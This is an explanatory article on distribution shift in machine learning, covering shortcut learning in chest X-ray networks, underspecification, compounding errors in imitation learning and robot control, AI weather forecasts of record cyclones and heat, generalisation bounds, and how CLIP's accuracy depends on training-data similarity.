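A rule that ignored the image and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same two-hospital test. The network could easily have done something similar, because a second network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two hospital systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an X-ray were enough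 on their own to identify the hospital.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers assembled training sets that differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

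The more useful the shortcut was, the better the network did on the standard test and the worse it appeared to do on the X-rays from Indiana. Only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise, but the growing gap between the two results is hard to explain without the shortcut.

Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's with 100% accuracy, because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The departments also had different pneumonia rates. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports the same weakness in networks that detect COVID-19, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

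### Equal scores, different networks

In the pneumonia case, a network had to use the shortcut to get the best possible test score. Often, though, several cues would work equally well on the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere.

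Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the parameters' starting values. On ordinary pictures, all 50 were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear correlation between a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures and on corrupted ones, so an engineer who picked the best of the 50 on the standard test would have learned almost nothing about which was most accurate on pixelated pictures.

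The same thing happened with a system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The researchers trained ten versions with different random seeds and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

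Pretraining on a large data set reduced the problem but didn't remove it. BiT, an image model pretrained on about 300 million pictures, classified 55% of the pixelated images correctly, compared with 20% for the smaller networks. But when D'Amour and colleagues adapted it 30 times with different random choices, the standard deviation of its accuracy was still about 20 times as large on low-contrast pictures as on ordinary ones. Two versions of BiT disagreed on about a quarter of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 9% of standard photographs of the same kinds of object. The study dates from 2020 and current models are much larger, but the underlying reason still applies, because a test on familiar data can't distinguish between cues that always agree on that data.

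Two networks with identical scores could therefore respond differently to the officer at the red light. One may have learned to follow the traffic light, and the other to follow the car in front. If those cues hardly ever conflict in the recordings, which one a network uses may depend on chance.

### How small errors compound

The networks described so far make one judgement at a time, and a mistake about one X-ray doesn't affect the next one. When a network drives a car, its mistakes change the situations it faces later. Suppose it has learned to steer by copying recordings of a careful driver, a method known as behavioural cloning. The driver stayed in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car that has drifted towards the kerb. If a small error by the network takes the car there, the situation is unfamiliar and the network is likely to make another error.

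Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let the trip have T steps, let each step cost at most 1 if it goes wrong, and let e be the probability that the network errs in a situation typical of the driver's recordings. In the worst case the network never recovers from its first error, and everything after it goes wrong. An error can occur at any of T steps and spoil up to T steps, so the expected cost is at most

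e · T · T = eT²

For e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 100 spoiled steps. A car that never recovers from an error would spoil about 48 steps on average, because it has roughly a 10% chance of erring at some point, and on average about half the trip is then left. If each error spoiled only one step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be eT = 0.1.

More recordings of good driving reduce e, but they don't show the network how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that does. In its simplest form it has four steps:

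1. Train a network on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The expert's labels now cover the situations that the network's own mistakes produce. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds the expected extra cost is about u·e·T, plus a constant term that further rounds reduce. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a step, u is about 1 and the extra cost is about 0.1. If recovery takes ten steps, the extra cost is about 1. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at 100. The error rate e is now measured in the network's own situations,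 which are messier than the expert's, so in practice it may be higher than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A simple controller trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were all much alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a controller that only copied its expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting free. DAgger fixed this too. Using DAgger on a real road would be riskier, because somebody has to let a half-trained network make mistakes.

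### Compounding in robots and large pretrained models

Ross and Bagnell's analysis works best when there are only a few possible actions, so that the network either matches the expert or doesn't. But a steering angle can take any value, so the network will almost always be slightly off, and the outcome depends on whether these small deviations die out or grow. If a deviation doubles at every step, a thousandth of a millimetre becomes more than a kilometre in 30 steps.

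Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that exponential growth of this kind can occur even when disturbances in the system naturally fade and the expert's behaviour is simple and smooth. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the expert's recordings. The corrections that steady one system destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates the expert closely will go wrong in one of them. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the controllers they had trained.

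The result applies to controllers that respond smoothly to the current situation and learn only from the expert's recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that the problem goes away if the recordings are varied enough. Language models are less prone to this problem because they choose from a fixed list of words and word fragments. With discrete choices, errors compound at most polynomially, and in some cases the right loss function prevents compounding.

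One way to get varied recordings is to disturb the expert's actions at random during the demonstration, so that the data includes the corrections. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. In theory, then, DAgger's repeated questions to the expert are unnecessary. In a simulation of a humanoid robot, random disturbance was also more reliable than DAgger, which suffered from the poor quality of the learner's own attempts. However, the proof covers only small deviations from what the expert does, so it doesn't help with events unlike any of the demonstrations.

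Developers of robots mostly use another remedy, action chunking, in which the network plans several actions from one camera image and carries them out before it uses a new one. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with two alternatives on standard tests in simulation. One network chose each action from the latest image. The other also chose one action at a time, but from an image several steps old. These are some of the success rates:

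| Test | Latest image | Action chunks | Older image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 varied tasks) | 69% | 89% | 94% |
| Libero-10 | 20% | 89% | 87% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% |

An older image can work better than the latest one partly because errors have had less time to build up in it, so it looks more like the training data. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, the error of a network that uses the latest image grows as 2^H over H steps. With chunks or a delay of k steps, it grows at most as (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, this reduces the growth factor from about 10^30 to about 10^10, which is still far too large, but real robots rarely meet the worst case. If the network's commands are target positions for the robot's arm, the growth is only of order H², as in Ross and Bagnell's bound, and chunking divides it by k.

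Pauses in human demonstrations explain some of the rest. People demonstrating how to open a drawer, for example, tend to pause when they reach the handle. A network that receives only the latest image has no information about how long the pause has lasted, so it may move at the wrong moment and reach a situation that the demonstrations never showed. On the harder tests, chunking also helps by combining predictions from images of different ages, much as a group of models combines predictions from its members.

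This research still applies to large pretrained robot models. Lazzati and colleagues report that nearly all of them use action chunking. They also tested π0.5, one such model, which controls robots from images and written instructions. A version adapted to the Libero tasks did just as well with delayed images as with chunks, as smaller networks had. But with either technique, a robot will react late to a rare event, such as a child running in front of it while it is halfway through a chunk or acting on an image ten steps old.

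## AI weather forecasts of storms and heat beyond the record

It is often hard to tell whether a gap in the training data caused a network to fail on a rare event. Researchers can test this by removing one kind of event from the data, retraining the network and seeing what changes. Weather suits this experiment well because researchers can locate every major storm in decades of public data.

AI weather models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. A typical network takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. Physics-based models instead solve the equations of atmospheric motion, which apply to record storms as much as to ordinary ones.

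### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the experiment on Nvidia's AI model FourCastNet. A gray swan is a tail event that is missing from the training data.

The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the cyclone. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. The researchers made five training sets from the data for 1979–2015:

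- the full data
- the data without any moment at which pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed Category 3–5 cyclones worldwide and a quarter of the data
- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different initial conditions.

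One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 mph in a single day in 2023. Networks trained on the full data or the random cut forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Networks trained without strong cyclones predicted in every forecast that Lee would first weaken, and they predicted that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for five days. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues put Lee's actual pressure at 960 hPa.

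The other storms followed the same pattern. Without strong cyclones in their training data, the networks tracked a storm's intensification for about a day, then predicted almost no further deepening once the real pressure approached 988 hPa. If the storm was already below that pressure when a forecast began, they predicted it would weaken back towards the pressures in their training data. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

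The problem would not have shown up in the usual scores, because all three kinds of network were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 cyclones. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, since a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The networks had trained on many pressures below 988 hPa, which are common in storms outside the tropics. This didn't help, probably because those storms work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released by condensing water, and its winds rise steeply as its pressure falls. Pressure and wind are much less closely linked in mid-latitude storms.

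Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong cyclones in the western Pacific still predicted that every test storm there would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Results for the North Atlantic were similar. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist only because the networks had fewer intense cyclones to learn from.

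The networks trained on the full data had examples of strong cyclones, which the failing networks lacked, and they forecast the intensification. Their success did not depend on learning the balance between wind and pressure that holds near the centre of real cyclones, because their forecasts broke it too.

### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

A real event in April 2024 let researchers look for the same kind of transfer between regions. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages rainfall over larger areas, the 12-hour total around the city peaked at 60 mm. The highest value for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

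Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm even eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

The researchers considered two explanations for the successes. The models could have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they could have learned from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong, which the researchers call translocation. The flow of moisture into Dubai was unprecedented for the area, but the training data contained many similar storms across the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. The models' behaviour after further training on modified data also pointed to translocation, and the researchers found no evidence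 of extrapolation.

This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment because GraphCast was not retrained from scratch without those storms, as that would have cost too much. ECMWF's own physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so this was not something only AI models could do.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Single storms can't show how AI models do on records in general, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collects every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set many heat records at neighbouring points.

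Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if something capped their forecasts near that record. They concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a KIT press release (2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

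### Why squared error mutes extremes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) that much of this result came from how the comparison was set up. The three AI models each give a single forecast. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes.

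Suppose that, given everything anyone can measure today, tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 36°C and a 20% chance of being 41°C, and the local record is 40°C. These are the expected squared errors of three possible forecasts:

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 36°C | 0.2 × 5² = 5 |
| 37°C | 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4 |
| 41°C | 0.8 × 5² = 20 |

A model trained perfectly on squared error forecasts 37°C. It never predicts a record in this situation, although it has learned the odds exactly, and its forecast is 4°C too low whenever the record is broken. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on absolute error instead, which makes the median the best forecast. The median here is 36°C, so a model of that kind would underestimate the extreme even more. HRES simulates one way the weather could develop, so it can produce 41°C.

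Averaging can also account for errors that grow with the margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that if researchers pick out the days that turned out most extreme, even an ideal average forecast will be too mild on them, and increasingly so for more extreme days. In the simplest case, with bell-shaped distributions, if a share s of the variation is predictable, then on days that end up y degrees above normal

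average shortfall = (1 − s) · y

With s = 0.9, the forecast is on average 1°C too low on days 10°C above normal and 1.5°C too low on days 15°C above normal. The error grows in proportion to how far the temperature is above normal, even without any failure to extrapolate.

A detail in the original study supports the reply. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year 2020. HRES still did better on that year's records, so a lack of similar events in training can hardly be the whole reason GraphCast did worse.

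But averaging does not explain why HRES did better. On record days, a simulation drawn at random from a perfect set of possible outcomes would fall short by the same amount, on average, as the mean of the set. In the example above, it would give 36°C four times out of five, even on days when the temperature reached 41°C. The gap between HRES and the AI models was also widest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should mute extremes least. HRES still did better when Zhang and colleagues shifted every model's forecasts up and down to compare missed records with false alarms.

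The choice of reference data seems to be part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. This is common practice, but the two datasets differ in which events count as records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with only 317,268 appearing in both.

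Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against the same data. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat all three when it was the operational analysis. For the strength of record winds, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference. So Zhang and colleagues' finding is better supported for wind than for temperature.

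### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because they are trained on the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of its GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts on heat in 2022.

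Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. For instance, the temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier.

A standard statistical correction closes much of this gap. It cut the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, as low as WeatherNext 2's, but it also made the ensemble predict too many records. On a score that counts false alarms as well as misses, the corrected ensemble improved on the raw one by 14% for forecasts three days ahead, compared with 24% for WeatherNext 2.

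AI's advantage is also smaller when forecasts are compared with weather station measurements. At 5,778 stations, 62–63% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, and 50–52% were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles. This is the fairest of the comparisons because neither AI model was trained directly on station data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test on four AI ensembles, again for 2022 but with records from 1979–2021. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI models scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble with the heat record as the threshold, and 55–62% better with a threshold far above it. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On the heat records that did occur, WeatherNext 2's errors were 3% larger than the physics-based ensemble's, and 18% larger on the most extreme ones, though there were only 28 of those.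 On the most extreme cold records, its error was about half the physics-based ensemble's. Results for wind were mixed.

### Good positions, weak winds

Cyclones are a harder test than heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than the physics-based ensemble did. It also located the strongest winds within a storm more accurately.

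FGN's peak winds were too weak, while those of the physics-based ensemble were within 10% of the reference on average. The range of storm strengths in FGN's forecasts was closer to that in ERA5 than to that in the operational analysis, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on the operational analysis. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, so FGN may have learned this bias from its earlier training on ERA5. If so, the error comes from the training data, and more years of the same data would not remove it.

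These results fit the cyclone experiment, in which even the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the storms' paths well. An accurate path forecast is therefore little evidence that a model can handle a storm of unfamiliar strength.

### Two meanings of "unprecedented"

The studies tested different things, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. As *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes, an event without precedent in one place may have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data. The heat in London in July 2022 broke the local record, but the training data probably contains comparable heatwaves in France or Spain. By contrast, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones worldwide, so their model had no examples from any region to learn from.

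The argument about averages does not refute their result either. All the FourCastNet networks had the same design and training method and differed only in their training data. Those trained on strong cyclones did forecast very low pressures.

The studies also differ in how the records relate to the training years:

| Study | Training data ends | What counted as new | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|
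| Sun and colleagues | 2015 | Category 5 cyclones, with Category 3–5 removed from training | 2018–2023 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2017, or 2019 for GraphCast's 2020 forecasts | Beyond the local record for 1979–2017 | 2018 and 2020 |
| Wessel and colleagues | 2021 for WeatherNext 2 | Above the local record for 1979–2017 | 2022 |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | 2018 to 2021, depending on the model | Beyond the local record for 1979–2021 | 2022 |

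Some of the heat records that Wessel and colleagues counted may therefore not have been new to WeatherNext 2, because a hotter day could have occurred at the same place between 2018 and 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues accounted for those years, and the AI models still did better overall. The two replies show that AI ensembles can compete with physics-based models on local heat records, which is what matters to most forecasters. But each reply covers only one year, and neither removed anything from the training data, so they don't test how the models would handle a kind of event with no precedent anywhere on the globe. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. Settling that question would require retraining a probabilistic model with a whole class of extremes removed from its data.

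For now, forecasters have good reason to keep physics-based models running. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models generally depend on them for training data and starting conditions, so AI forecasts would deteriorate if physics-based modelling did. The two can also work together. A study cited in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* found that feeding output from the AI model Pangu-Weather into a regional physics-based model extended useful forecasts of extreme rain from 3 days to 8.5 during the July 2023 floods in North China.

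### Generating storms that the record lacks

If the difficulty is a lack of examples, engineers could try to generate more. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of a storm and generates many ways its rainfall could continue. They trained it on hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024.

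Researchers tested whether StormGen could go beyond its training data by retraining it without the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity, and this share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe. From a single hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen generated 64 storms lasting between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the reference record of Harvey.

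StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet, which helps explain their different results. The StormGen researchers told the model to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. The StormGen researchers also withheld extreme combinations of duration and intensity, so the remaining data could still include very long storms and very intense ones separately.

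StormGen is instead useful for giving planners a wider range of storms to test flood defences against. For two catchments near Houston, a catalogue of 12 historical storms covered 60% of a separate set of flood patterns, and adding generated storms raised this to 76%. The researchers caution that planners should treat the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record, because StormGen tends to generate longer and wetter storms and would distort estimates of how often such storms occur.

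## How performance follows similarity to the training data

FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones in the western Pacific after training on strong cyclones elsewhere, but failed when its training data contained no strong cyclones at all. Its performance depended on whether the test storms resembled something in the training data. To predict how other networks will perform, researchers need a way to measure that resemblance, and they have tried several.

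### A limit on the error in new conditions

The best-known theoretical result is the Ben-David bound, which takes its name from the computer scientist Shai Ben-David. It applies to every model in a chosen family, such as all networks of one design:

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + d/2 + λ

The distance d reflects how differently the family's models can behave in the two sets of conditions. Suppose two models disagree at 2% of junctions in Phoenix and 12% in Boston, a difference of 10 percentage points. d is twice the largest such difference for any pair of models in the family. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two cities that any single model in the family achieves.

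The proof compares a network with that best model. In Boston, the network can be wrong only where the best model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher in Boston than in Phoenix, and in Phoenix they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Suppose a network and the reference each err at 1% of junctions in Phoenix, the reference errs at 2% in Boston, and d/2 is 10%. The network then errs at no more than 14% of junctions in Boston. For deep networks, though, d/2 is usually much larger. The family contains so many functions that, if snowy pictures are easy to tell from dry ones, it probably includes two networks that agree on every dry picture and give opposite answers on every snowy one. In that case d/2 is 100%, and the bound rules out no error rate. The real network may still handle snow well,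 because d/2 is calculated from the worst pair of networks in the family.

Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled pictures, but estimating λ requires correct labels from the new conditions, which they often lack. In the example of the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, d is zero, but λ is 100% because any model is wrong about each picture either before or after the swap. A small distance between the inputs therefore guarantees nothing unless some model could do well in both conditions.

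In lecture slides, Tian (2024) splits a related bound into parts that match the kinds of shift described earlier. The bound is the lowest error achievable in the new conditions plus terms for learning from a finite sample, changes in the right answers, and changes in the inputs. The term for changes in the inputs is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. Once that distance reaches one half, this bound permits any error rate too. The distance is also hard to estimate from samples, which is one reason Ben-David uses disagreement between models.

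### Straight lines between test sets

Measurements have been more informative than the bounds. For years the standard test in computer vision was ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories and a separate test set. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure. Models did worse on the new set, although its pictures were supposed to be of the same kind.

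*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) gives scores for several versions of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI introduced. CLIP learns to match web images with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match.

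| Version of CLIP | Original ImageNet test | Re-collected test | Sketches of the same categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, 400 million images | 63.4% | 56.0% | 42.3% |
| Open-source, 413 million images | 62.9% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Retrained on 201 million images, including ImageNet | 68.7% | 59.7% | 50.2% |

All three lost between 7 and 9 percentage points on the re-collected test.

Researchers who plot many models' accuracy on an old test set against their accuracy on a new one often find that the points lie close to a straight line. The line for models trained on ImageNet, for example, implies that a model with 68% accuracy on the original test will get only about 14% of the sketches right. Engineers can label a modest sample from the new conditions, test a few existing models on it, and use the resulting line to estimate how the next model will do.

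But the line depends on the training data. CLIP sits far above the ImageNet line for sketches, and researchers call the height above that line a model's effective robustness. The first two CLIP versions in the table, which learned from different collections of web images, are almost equally accurate on the original test but differ by 7 points on sketches.

The relation can also disappear or reverse. In the pneumonia experiments, the training sets that gave the best scores at the familiar hospitals gave the worst scores in Indiana, because the networks had learned a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation among their 50 classifiers, but this is a weaker exception because the classifiers scored so similarly on ordinary pictures that any correlation would have been hard to see.

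### How much CLIP owes to near neighbours

The simplest explanation for CLIP's success with sketches is that its training images came from the web, which has many sketches. About 3% of the test sketches had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, the open collection of captioned web images used to train the open-source version of CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet.

To see how much this mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used another CLIP model to convert every image into a long list of numbers. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the model represents the images identically. For each test image, they found the most similar image in the training data. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of sketches whose closest training image was almost a duplicate.

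This correlation doesn't prove that the neighbours helped, because an odd drawing may be both hard to recognise and unlike anything on the web. To test this, the researchers started with about 200 million training images, removed 50, 100 or 150 million of them, and retrained CLIP from scratch. They chose which images to remove in three ways: most similar to the test set first, least similar first, or at random. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images than when they removed the same number at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images slightly improved accuracy.

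Cuts of this size remove far more than the training images most similar to the test images. For a more precise test, the researchers deleted every training image that resembled a test sketch more than ImageNet's closest image did. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left the training data no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. If the deleted images fully explained its lead over the ImageNet line, accuracy should have fallen to around 14%, the level the line predicts for a model of this quality. Roughly 85% of the lead therefore remained.

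When the researchers did the same for six test sets at once, removing 12.4 million images, accuracy on sketches was 44.1%. On a set of paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions, it fell from 72.9% to 67.9%. They concluded that CLIP had learned more general features from a large and varied collection. However, for a test sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but left plenty of sketches of other things.

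### Removing every drawing

A year later, the same group addressed this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these to train a classifier to sort the rest of the data. With it, they found that around 11 million renditions had remained after the earlier study removed 12.4 million images.

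The researchers then assembled 57 million images that the classifier identified as photographs, with a threshold strict enough for it to be right about 98% of the time. They trained CLIP on these and compared it with versions trained on equally large collections that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which had mixed the two styles:

| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
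|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP kept less than half of its accuracy on them. The loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The test may have slightly understated the loss, because a 2% error rate would leave about a million images of other kinds among the "photographs".

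The two studies' measurements are compatible, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present theirs as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. Removing the training images most similar to the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 5 points, while removing the whole style lowered it by more than 20. CLIP could manage without a close match to a test sketch as long as it had trained on other drawings. The same pattern appeared with cyclones from another ocean.

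Learning from photographs did help with renditions. CLIP's 17.8% is well above chance, and the more photographs a model had learned from, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy. A little data of a new kind is therefore much more useful to a network that has already learned from a lot of related data. The researchers expect their results to hold for larger training sets because the loss was so stable across the sizes they tried. Few common visual styles are missing from the training data of today's largest image models.

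### Step-by-step reasoning in a small artificial world

It is even harder to know what a language model's training data contained, because developers rarely publish it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models only on data from a tiny world they invented. They were studying chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

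The world consists of strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the string after each step. On combinations from their training data, the models got every problem completely right. On others, they failed in revealing ways:

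| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move | move–replace | 0% | 100% |

In the upper row, the models had practised moving a letter both before and after replacing, but never twice in succession. They wrote out correct reasoning but gave a wrong answer. In the lower row, they followed the order they had learned instead of the one in the problem. Their answers were still correct because these two operations give the same result in either order.

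Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues infer that such models reproduce patterns from their training data, and that their apparent reasoning breaks down even when the input differs moderately from that data. They found similar behaviour in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

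Yet the models quickly learned to handle the missing combination when the researchers continued training them with a few examples of it, about 1.5 in every 10,000. They must therefore have been capable of learning the task.

The most serious objection is that this training was very narrow. A model trained on only two operations and three ways of combining them is unlikely to learn that operations can be combined freely. Large language models learn from a huge variety of combinations, and variety also allowed ReLU networks to extrapolate straight lines correctly. Zhao and colleagues cite other studies which found that language models generalise reliably when new problems share an underlying structure with the training data.

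Zhao and colleagues also tested their problems on two ready-made models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, and found similar trends. But they first had to fine-tune the models on the artificial data, which may have made them narrow in the same way. They also prove a bound based on total variation distance. Like Ben-David's, it limits how much worse a model can do when the data shifts, so it can't show that a model must do worse. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure this distance for commercial models because the training data is secret.

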